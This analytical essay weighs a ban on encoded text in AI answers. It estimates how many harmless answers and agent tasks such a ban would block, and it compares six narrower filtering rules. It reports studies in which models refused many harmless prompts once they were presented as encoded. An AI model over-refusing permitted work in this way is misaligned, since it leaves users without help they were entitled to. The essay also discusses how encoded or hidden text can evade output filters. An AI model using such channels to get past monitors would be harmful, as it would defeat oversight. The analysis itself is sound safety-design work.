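The first pattern counts line breaks as part of a run, so it matches some harmless text that spans several lines. Two full git hashes on consecutive lines match because they make a run of 81 characters. A shopping list of fifteen one-word items on separate lines also matches if it has no bullets or commas.

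The filter removes a file only if a single match is longer than 1,024 characters or if matches make up more than half of the file. Applied to a model's answers, the same thresholds would allow a SHA-256 hash inside a 500-character explanation, where it is 13% of the text, but would block an answer that consisted of the hash alone, even if the user had asked for only the hash.

The definition is much narrower than a blanket ban. It doesn't cover ROT13, Cherokee, most short strings or the entire login page. It was also used to filter training data, where mistakes matter less than they do when answering users. Lozhkov and colleagues still had more than 900 billion tokens after filtering, so losing a harmless file hardly affected them, but a user notices a lost answer. The definition is most useful for a low estimate that counts only long strings.

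### How much of the traffic is programming?

The share of answers that a ban would block is a sum over the different kinds of use:

B = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + *s*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *s* is a use's share of all answers, and *p* is the chance that an answer for that use contains text the ban covers. If programming made up 10% of answers and 5% of those contained encoded text, programming would add 0.5 percentage points to the total.

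Several companies have published figures that can stand in for *s*, but these vary widely. Anthropic (2026) matched a week of conversations from February to a list of occupations and found that 35% of the conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website, were computer and mathematical tasks. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted conversations by their main output instead, and about a sixth were code and technical work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025 and put computer programming at 4.2%.

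Much of the gap between Anthropic's two figures probably exists because they count different things. If someone asks Claude why a program crashes, the task belongs to computing but the output is an explanation. Programmers were also leaving the Claude.ai chat website for Claude Code, which neither figure includes. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% among requests sent directly from developers' programs.

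The ChatGPT figure counts messages, not conversations, and covers only consumer accounts. Chatterji and colleagues think ChatGPT and Claude also attract different kinds of users. The earlier Claude study they used for comparison left out conversations unrelated to any occupation, which makes programming's share look larger. In ChatGPT, technical help of all kinds fell from 12% of messages to around 5% within a year, perhaps because programmers moved to specialized tools. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends to September 2026, still excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI says it probably understates technical use.

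The formula uses the number of answers, but none of these studies counts answers. A programming conversation with thirty answers and a recipe request with one would each count as one conversation.

### A low and a high estimate for a chat product

The chances in this table are assumptions. The programming shares are the published figures, used as if they were shares of answers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
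|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about programming (published share) | 4.2% | 16.7% | 35% |
| Chance that one contains encoded text (assumed) | 2% | 10% | 15% |
| Chance for any other answer (assumed) | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| **Share of all answers blocked** | **0.10%** | **2.0%** | **5.6%** |
| Roughly | 1 in 970 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 18 |

In the low case, the sum is 0.042 × 0.02 + 0.958 × 0.0002 = 0.00103.

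The 2% figure is close to the only available evidence, which is that 1.7% of the WildChat conversations with code contained something like a key. That figure would suit a rule that covered only long strings, as StarCoder 2's does. The 15% figure would suit a stricter rule that also covered web color codes, percent-encoded links and short identifiers. Zhong and colleagues found that web design was the most common topic in coding conversations, at 9.6%, and almost every web page has a color code. JSON, a data format in which programs often store identifiers, tied with Python as the most frequent language in the models' code.

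The high result is 54 times the low one. Both uncertain factors contribute about equally, because in the high case the programming share is 8 times as large and the assumed chance for programming answers is 7.5 times as large. Even the low result is twice the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's newer weapons filter refused.

A provider could easily measure the most important number in this estimate instead of assuming it. If it checked 2,000 randomly chosen programming answers and found encoded text in 40, the true rate would probably be between about 1.5% and 2.7%.

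ChatGPT's consumer users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If each message gets one answer, a blanket ban would block about 2.7 million answers a day in the low case. With the high-case chances and ChatGPT's low programming share, it would block 1.1% of answers, or 29 million a day. More than 40% of those would be unrelated to programming. In a product for the general public, links, puzzles and scientific notation could matter nearly as much as code.

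Like any average, these totals would barely register the losses of a small group such as a Cherokee class.

### Why small rates add up for a coding agent

A person in a chat can ask again after a block, but an agent may need hundreds of steps to finish one task, and a block at any of them can interrupt it. If the ban blocks a share *q* of steps, and one step's chance doesn't depend on another's, the chance of at least one interruption in *n* steps is

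1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

At 0.1% per step, a task with 200 steps has a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

The same sum over kinds of use gives a low and a high rate per step. If 10% of steps deal with version control, packages or cloud servers, and 1% of those contain text the ban covers, the low rate is 0.1%. An agent could keep the rate this low by letting tools such as `npm install` handle the long strings. If the shares are instead 20% and 25%, the high rate is 5%. Even the high rate is far below the rate in the repair of the faulty commit, where five of the seven steps contained a hash.

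| Blocked steps | Task of 20 steps | Task of 200 steps | Task of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low case) | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5% (high case) | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An operator who wanted to interrupt no more than 1% of 200-step tasks could block only about one step in 20,000.

These figures assume that the filter checks every command the agent writes. If it checks only the final message to the user, it affects the agent only slightly more often than a chatbot. Treating steps as independent also probably overstates how many tasks are interrupted, because hashes come in clusters. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks of 200 steps each and the filter blocks 200 steps, or 0.1%. If the blocks fall at random, they interrupt about 181 tasks, but if they come in groups of ten, because some tasks involve lock files and most don't, they interrupt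 only 20. Those 20 tasks would be nearly impossible to finish, however, and the same people would keep running into the blocks.

A capable agent that is interrupted can look for another command, but if it finds none, there may be nobody around to help. In Anthropic's June report, people who wrote a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Someone who starts a job with a single prompt and leaves may return to find that it stopped partway through.

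### Would tests for excessive refusal notice?

The estimate so far covers only answers that contain encoded text. A model trained to obey a ban might also refuse harmless requests that merely mention encoding, and the best-known tests for excessive refusal would not reveal it. XSTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, like a question about how to kill a frozen program. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, searched the papers that introduced both tests and found no mention of encoding, ciphers or base64.

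Of 11 papers reviewed on attacks that disguise a request, only one reported how often models refused harmless requests in the same disguise. In that study, Handa and colleagues rewrote 50 dangerous prompts to be harmless but keep their alarming words, then encoded them with five ciphers. With one of the ciphers, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless prompts as unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues then ran their own, larger test on four small open models. They took 100 harmless prompts on sensitive topics and sent each in three forms: in plain English, in plain English after a sentence saying the request was encoded, and, after that same sentence, with some of the prompt's letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet. The table shows how many prompts each model refused.

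| Model | Plain English | Plain English, announced as encoded | Letters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% |

Llama refused most of the prompts once the introduction described them as encoded, although it could read every word. Anthropic's advice to explain an encoded string in the surrounding text might therefore backfire with some other models. Llama also refused 98% of the harmful prompts with replaced letters, so it was no longer distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. It would still have scored excellently on a safety test that used only harmful prompts.

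The result depends on the format as well as the model. With a bold alphabet that mathematicians use, Llama refused 41% of the harmless prompts, Qwen 9% and Tülu 6%. Mistral could not read it. The automatic judge also counted answers as refusals when they only repeated the encoded text or went off topic. One reviewer put 49% of the refusals they checked in this group, and another put 63%. Such answers help the user no more than a refusal does, but an operator would need a more capable model, rather than a more lenient one, to fix them.

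Training can reduce these refusals. Tülu's developers released versions from several stages of its training. Between the first and the last, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 45% to 16% when the prompts were in plain English and from 79% to 48% when letters were replaced. The gap between the two forms hardly changed, going from 34 to 32 percentage points.

Filters can also block harmless answers. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to decrypt short harmless texts. Without a filter, it perfectly decrypted 90% of the texts in the Caesar cipher. A filter that removed improbable text cut this to 10%. It didn't affect the results for Morse code, probably because a long run of dots and dashes is fairly easy to predict. Llama Guard, which filters by meaning, left the Caesar result almost unchanged, at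 88% when it checked the questions and 91% when it checked the answers.

Llama Guard blocked few of the harmless encoded questions, partly because it could not read them, and it also let most of the harmful ones through. It caught far more when it checked the answers, which were in plain English. A ban would apply to the reverse case, where the question is readable and the answer is encoded. Both studies tested how models respond to encoded requests, and neither included the case most relevant to a ban, where someone makes a harmless request in plain English for an encoded answer, such as an icon for a web page.

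### What it costs to stop one harmful answer

Under the middle estimate, 20,000 of every million answers contain encoded text. This example assumes that 10 of those hide something harmful. The 10 is invented, because no provider appears to have published a figure. A ban that worked exactly as designed would block all 10, along with 19,990 harmless answers, or 1,999 for each harmful one. That means 99.95% of the blocked answers would be harmless.

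If each harmless block costs the user $5, stopping one harmful answer costs about $10,000. In general, the cost is

*c* × (1 − *h*) / *h*

where *c* is the cost of one harmless block and *h* is the share of encoded answers that hide harm, here 10 in 20,000.

The $5 is also an assumption. Anthropic valued the tasks that people brought to Claude.ai in February 2026 at an average wage of $47.90 an hour, so $5 pays for about six minutes of work. That seems generous for a programmer who only has to run a command, but far too low for one who spends an afternoon looking for a fault in a working server.

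For casual questions, $5 is probably high. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI gave US consumers at least $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid. In mid-2024, ChatGPT's consumer users were sending about 451 million messages a day, or 165 billion a year. Dividing the value by the messages gives 59 cents a message. This figure is crude because the $97 billion covers only Americans but includes other AI products, while the messages come from ChatGPT users worldwide. An American's message was probably worth more.

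The next table varies both assumptions and shows the cost of stopping one harmful answer, rounded:

| Harmful answers among the 20,000 | $0.50 per block (38 seconds) | $5 per block (6 minutes) | $50 per block (1 hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |

The range is $10 to $1 million. A service that many people are attacking at once could be near the bottom of the table, and a ban would look cheap. A company's internal coding assistant, whose users are employees with no reason to hide anything, would be near the top right.

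Preventing one disaster can outweigh the cost of every harmless block. In the original example, the 19,990 harmless blocks cost about $100,000. If one of the 10 hidden answers would have helped a criminal shut down a hospital's computers at a cost of $1 million, the ban has saved ten times what it cost. Most harmful answers never lead to a crime, but the ban costs $10,000 per harmful answer stopped, so it breaks even if one in 100 of those answers would have caused a $1 million loss. For an attack that did $10 billion of damage, one in a million would be enough, which is why supporters of a ban tend to cite weapons rather than fraud.

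But the number of users also grows at that scale. At $5 per blocked answer, a ban applied to ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic would cause losses of about $14 million a day in the low case. It would have to prevent one $10 billion attack roughly every two years to pay for itself. In the high case, it would have to prevent one about every ten weeks.

A blocked answer counts as a success only if it prevents the attack. If half of the people whose harmful answers the ban blocks get the same help elsewhere, the cost of each success doubles. An operator also has some control over the $5 average loss per blocked harmless answer. If the model explained how to produce the harmless string with a free tool, and this cut the average loss to 50 cents, the ban in the low case could pay for itself by preventing one such attack in 20 years.

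## Which narrower rules would keep the ordinary uses?

Users lose less from a blocked answer if they are told how to produce the string themselves, but a narrower rule would block fewer answers. An operator who worries about text that a filter can't read has at least six alternatives to a blanket ban. They differ in what they stop, how long users wait and how much the company has to know about its users.

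### Decode the string and check what it says

The most direct alternative is to read the text instead of banning it:

1. A program looks for strings in standard formats, such as base64, hexadecimal and percent-encoding.
2. It decodes them.
3. The output filter checks the decoded text along with the rest of the answer.

Code-hosting companies already decode text to find leaked keys. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more* (2025), the site decodes base64 to look for about 20 kinds of access key, including Amazon's and Anthropic's, and by default blocks uploads that contain one. It doesn't block text just for being in base64. Gitleaks, a free scanner, can also decode strings repeatedly up to a chosen depth, but according to Kali Linux's documentation, this option is off by default.

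This rule would keep Kubernetes passwords, login headers and percent-encoded links, and icons if the filter can interpret pictures. It would also keep ROT13 hints, because a program can try well-known ciphers. The main loss would be hashes and keys, because decoding doesn't make them readable.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a decoding step in a system where a language model reads computer logs and recommends responses to attacks. The step is a simple program that reverses four kinds of disguise, including base64, and blocks a line only if it finds a known warning sign. It blocked none of 1,000 harmless log lines, but a typical line contained nothing to decode, so this is weak evidence that the step would let harmless base64 through.

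Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test in *Blind, Not Weak*. They picked harmless requests that models tend to refuse, 300 in text and 300 in images. A model transcribed any image and restated the request in plain words, and a filter then checked the restatement. In a stricter version, the filter also checked the undecoded text and blocked the request if either version looked harmful. The table shows the share of harmless requests refused when the filters protected Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model that refused 25.8% without any filter.

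| Filter | Filter alone | Decode, then check | Check before and after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 48.2% | 62.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 49.3% | 62.0% | 83.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 65.2% | 59.2% | 84.7% |
| ThinkGuard | 44.3% | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29.0% | 33.2% | 35.5% |

Across two models and five filters, decoding raised refusals in nine of the ten combinations. The extra check raised them further in all ten.

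Decoding can make a filter more or less strict. With WildGuard, it lowered refusals of requests sent as text from 79% to 68%. Refusals of images rose from 17% to 57%, because decoding made the requests readable to the filter, which wrongly flagged many of them. Checking the undecoded string as well brought more false alarms with every filter, so an operator who adopts this rule should be wary of checking both.

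These rates are far higher than everyday traffic would produce. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard rejected only 11 of 805 general requests, and 22 of 1,000 from a test of excessive refusal. The filters in the study by Zhang and colleagues also checked questions, whereas a filter replacing the ban would check answers.

Decoding with a language model is slow. For Zhang and colleagues, it required 2.2 times as many calls to the main model and took 1.9 times as long as using a filter alone. Koutidis and colleagues' full filter, which has a language model check both the question and the answer, wrongly blocked only one of the 1,000 log lines, but the median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single Apple computer. At that speed, the agent that reverted a faulty commit would wait over a minute for checks on the five steps that contain hashes.

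Smaller filters are much faster. The one in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) took 22 milliseconds on average and wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless items. But faster checking can miss more attacks. When Koutidis and colleagues had a small model decide which requests needed the full check, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds and the share of attacks caught fell from 94.5% to 58%.

### Have a program write the string

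An operator can also take the encoding away from the model:

1. The model writes the plain text and chooses an encoding from a list, for example "`admin:test` in base64".
2. The filter reads the text and the choice.
3. A trusted program encodes the text and inserts the result in the answer.

Koutidis and colleagues' system handles commands in much the same way. The model picks an action from a short list, such as blocking an internet address, and supplies the address. A program checks that the address is valid and builds the command from a template, so the model never writes the command itself.

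A program is also more likely to produce the correct string than a model writing it directly, and it can generate a properly random password.

This rule suits teachers and puzzle makers especially well. The filter reads THE CATS AND THE DOGS, while the student sees only the ciphertext and doesn't have to run Python. The model could also draw the 8-by-8 smiling face with dots and crosses, and a program would turn the drawing into bytes.

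To copy a hash, the model could write "the integrity value from step 5" and let the program fetch it. The filter still couldn't read the hash, but it would have a record of where the hash came from. An agent could then edit a lock file without writing any of the long values.

The rule doesn't help with Cherokee, because there is no plain version for a program to encode. It also works poorly for invented ciphers. If a puzzle maker wants a new one, the model has to write code for it, and checking what new code does is much harder than recognizing the name "base64".

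Running an encoder takes very little computing, but the provider has to build the feature into every product, including those that now have no tools. Users lose little privacy if the filter would have read the plain text anyway. But someone who wants a message encrypted with their own key would have to give the provider that key.

### Put the readable text beside the string

In a Kubernetes file, the model could add the meaning as a comment:

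`username: YWRtaW4=  # admin`

The check has three steps:

1. The filter finds the string and the readable text next to it.
2. It encodes the readable text itself.
3. It allows the string if the two match, and then checks the readable text for harm.

This would also catch the model's mistakes. If the model wrote `YWRtaX4=`, which decodes to `admi~`, the comparison would fail. Anthropic's advice to explain an encoded string in the surrounding text is a looser version of the same idea, but the explanation gives only the string's purpose, which the filter can't verify by decoding.

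A rule requiring readable text beside any encoded text would still allow login headers, links, lessons about tokens and explanations of disguised malware. It would also allow published test vectors, which already include the key and the message with the ciphertext. But it would ruin a ROT13 spoiler or a codebreaking exercise by printing the answer. Most hashes have no readable text to put beside them, and a JSON lock file couldn't include it as a comment because JSON doesn't allow comments.

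A Cherokee worksheet would still be useful with English next to each line, although a filter that can't process Cherokee couldn't confirm the translation. In a letter to a grandparent who reads only N'Ko, the translation would be clutter.

For base64, the readable text adds three characters for every four encoded ones, making the passage 75% longer. The comparison is quick and reveals nothing new about the user. Labels might make other safeguards more sensitive, as Zhang and colleagues found with Llama in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*.

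### Allow short strings and limit long ones

A length limit restricts how much hidden text an answer can contain, and enforcing it doesn't require decoding the text. Suppose an operator allows 100 encoded characters per string and 500 per answer. In base64, 100 characters hold 75 bytes, or about a dozen English words.

The check is simple:

1. A program finds strings that look encoded.
2. It counts their characters.
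3. It blocks the answer if one string or the total is over the limit.

The lodash value from the lock file, at 95 characters with its label, would just fit. The orange icon has 48 characters and the strings in the repair of the faulty commit total 225, so both would also be allowed. A limit of 64 characters per string would allow a SHA-256 hash but block the lodash value, so a small change in the limit can determine whether an agent finishes its work.

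A length limit would block long certificates, most pictures and the 228-digit sunscreen example. It would allow short cipher exercises for students, but these are harder to break because they contain fewer repeated letters. A caffeine molecule would fit easily, but most whole proteins would be too long. In a script that the filter can't read, the model could write a greeting but not a full letter.

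Measuring randomness is a poor substitute for measuring length when strings are short. *Rare Not Random*, an essay on finding leaked secrets, contrasts `aaaaaa111111`, which has low Shannon entropy (1 bit per character), with `xA9fP2qL0sRw`, which has high entropy (3.58 bits). But the measured entropy of a string with *n* characters can't exceed log₂ *n*, and a string reaches that maximum whenever all its characters are different. The ordinary word "ambidextrously" has 14 different letters, so it scores 3.81 bits, more than the random-looking string.

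Counting characters takes almost no computing or time and barely affects privacy, but it can't distinguish a harmless certificate from an encrypted message of the same length.

### Allow formats where people expect them

A random string looks less suspicious in a place where such strings belong:

1. The filter notes where the string appears, such as the `integrity` field of a lock file.
2. It checks the format, which in this case is `sha512-` and 88 characters.
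3. Where it can, it compares the string with a source, such as the user's message, a tool's output or the public list of packages.

The most valuable step is comparing encoded strings in the answer with those in the user's input. If a user pastes in a commit hash and the answer repeats it exactly, the user learns nothing new from the string, so the filter can allow it without decoding it. Models could then copy such strings again. Copies of private keys and access tokens would still need a separate check, because an agent might send them to someone else.

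Secret scanners already use context. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* describes a detector that decodes base64 and then checks the value's length, randomness and name. It ignores a random value called `object_id` because that name doesn't suggest a secret. The detector finds about 70 matches per million commits.

These scanners use context to decide when to block a string, whereas this rule would use it to decide when to allow one. If the operator forgets to list a format, people lose harmless answers until somebody notices. Rules about surrounding text are also easy to get wrong. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, a scanner found over 99% of test credentials in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52% when the credential ended in a particular character. The first fix looked reasonable but made two rules fail in a case they had previously handled.

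A narrower rule would still allow hashes, public keys, certificates and most web images, as well as chess positions and chemical formulas that a program can check. A filter could also allow N'Ko in reply to a message in N'Ko, though it couldn't check what the reply meant. Cipher exercises might be allowed in a product for schools but would look out of place elsewhere.

Most of these checks are fast, and most of the work is keeping the list up to date. Comparing strings with earlier messages requires keeping those messages during the task. Looking up packages on an outside service could reveal which ones a company uses, unless the operator keeps its own copy of the list.

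### Restrict only dangerous subjects or unverified users

The last rule leaves encoded text alone in most conversations:

1. A filter judges the subject from the request and the rest of the conversation.
2. If the subject is harmless, the model may write encoded text.
3. If the subject is dangerous, the system blocks encoded text or passes the request to a weaker model.
4. Users who have proved who they are and what they do get fewer restrictions.

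Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict some subjects by switching to another model, though not encoded text specifically. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company may send suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, and expects this to affect a very small share of traffic. Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 similarly fall back to an Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the user sees a notice and an answer labeled with the model's name, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the filter again if the original request is still in the conversation.

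A rule limited to dangerous subjects would hardly affect programmers, puzzle makers and most teachers. It would mainly hurt people who study computer security, along with chemists and biologists, whose formulas and sequences look encoded and concern the restricted subjects. Speakers of small languages would be unaffected only if the filter could process their language well enough to identify the subject.

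Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cybersecurity than Fable 5. The company still expects the filters to block some harmless work, but less often than when Fable 5 launched. Specialists can sometimes get an exemption. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards.

Users who prove their identity give up time and privacy. OpenAI checks the identity of individuals who want access to its cybersecurity program, and whether they use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic can require some users to submit a government ID and a selfie. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that business customers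 are exempt from that policy. A hobbyist or a student would therefore have to give up more than an employee of a large company. Wartime censorship was similarly harder on private letter writers than on banks.

Monitoring can also mean keeping conversations for longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, notes that Fable 5 came with a 30-day data retention requirement. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists catching new attacks and reducing false positives among the stated reasons. Engineers can more easily fix a filter that wrongly blocks commit hashes if they can look at the blocked answers, so improving accuracy here means giving up some privacy.

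### Uses and rules compared

The table shows how each rule would affect the main uses if an operator adopted only that rule and blocked whatever failed its test. "Partly" means the rule allows some common cases and blocks others. The length limits are 100 characters per string and 500 per answer.

| Use | Decode and check | Program writes it | Readable text beside it | Length limit | Expected format | Risky subjects only |
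|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded passwords, headers and links | kept | kept | kept | mostly kept | kept | kept |
| Images inside web pages | partly | kept | partly | tiny ones only | kept | kept |
| Commit hashes and lock files | lost | kept if a program copies them | lost | partly | kept | kept |
| Certificates and public keys | lost | kept if a program copies them | lost | short keys only | kept | kept |
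| Test vectors for ciphers | partly | kept | kept | partly | kept | kept |
| Cipher exercises, puzzles and spoilers | partly | kept for standard ciphers | lost | partly | partly | mostly kept |
| Rare scripts and small languages | partly | lost | partly | mostly lost | partly | partly |
| Chemical, biological and game notation | partly | partly | partly | partly | mostly kept | partly |
| Main cost | delay and computing | building the tool | longer answers | almost none | upkeep | privacy |

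An operator can combine these rules. Letting a program write new strings, and allowing exact copies of strings that the user or a tool supplied, would cover nearly all the programming tasks and most of the puzzles. The quick checks could run first, and the slow ones only on strings that are still unexplained. No combination fully protects people who write in Adlam or Cherokee, because every rule that requires reading their text depends on a filter that works in their language.

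### The case for banning encoded text outright

Supporters of a full ban can point out that all six alternatives have more parts that can fail than a ban does. A decoder may not support a format, a list of exceptions may be out of date, and an identity check may approve the wrong person. The scanner's faulty first repair is a small example of what can happen when engineers keep adjusting detailed rules.

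A ban on named formats is simple to enforce because a program can look for their patterns. An outside auditor can run the same program on a sample of answers and get the same result. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, suggest rules about form because a filter can quickly verify whether a pattern is present. A ban on everything unreadable has less of this advantage, since it depends on what a particular filter can read.

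The ban also doesn't require anyone to guess a user's purpose. If two people ask for the same encrypted string, one to test software and the other to hide instructions for a weapon, the filter blocks both requests. Providers don't have to check identity documents or favor large companies over students, either.

The argument for a ban is most persuasive for the most dangerous subjects. In a conversation about making a nerve agent, hardly anyone needs a base64 icon, and one answer that the filter can't read could do enormous harm. A ban there would block strings the filter can't interpret, instead of relying on the filter to recognize the harmless ones. Strictness is also easier to justify by the break-even calculation when the possible loss is large and few legitimate users are affected. If the alternative is to delay a useful model, an operator can start with a broad block and narrow it later,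 as Anthropic did with biology.

A theoretical result limits what any of these rules can guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can, in general, verify what an answer means, because the recipient may interpret it using a method the filter lacks.

Passing a check under these alternatives is therefore evidence that a string is safe, but not proof. Decoding the string shows its content in a standard format, and checking for an expected format shows only that the string fits where it appears. Better decoders or longer lists can't give an operator a guarantee about what the string means.

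The ban can't provide that guarantee either. It can keep strings of a listed form out of answers, but ordinary sentences can also carry hidden messages, which is why wartime censors worried about flower orders. "No unread channel" is therefore accurate only in the sense that the filter can parse every word as ordinary language.

The ban and the alternatives differ in practice in how much unreadable text they let through and how many harmless answers they block. Operators can measure both on their own traffic. On the most dangerous subjects, operators also need safeguards that don't depend on interpreting the answer, such as checking the request before the model replies or giving the task to a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.
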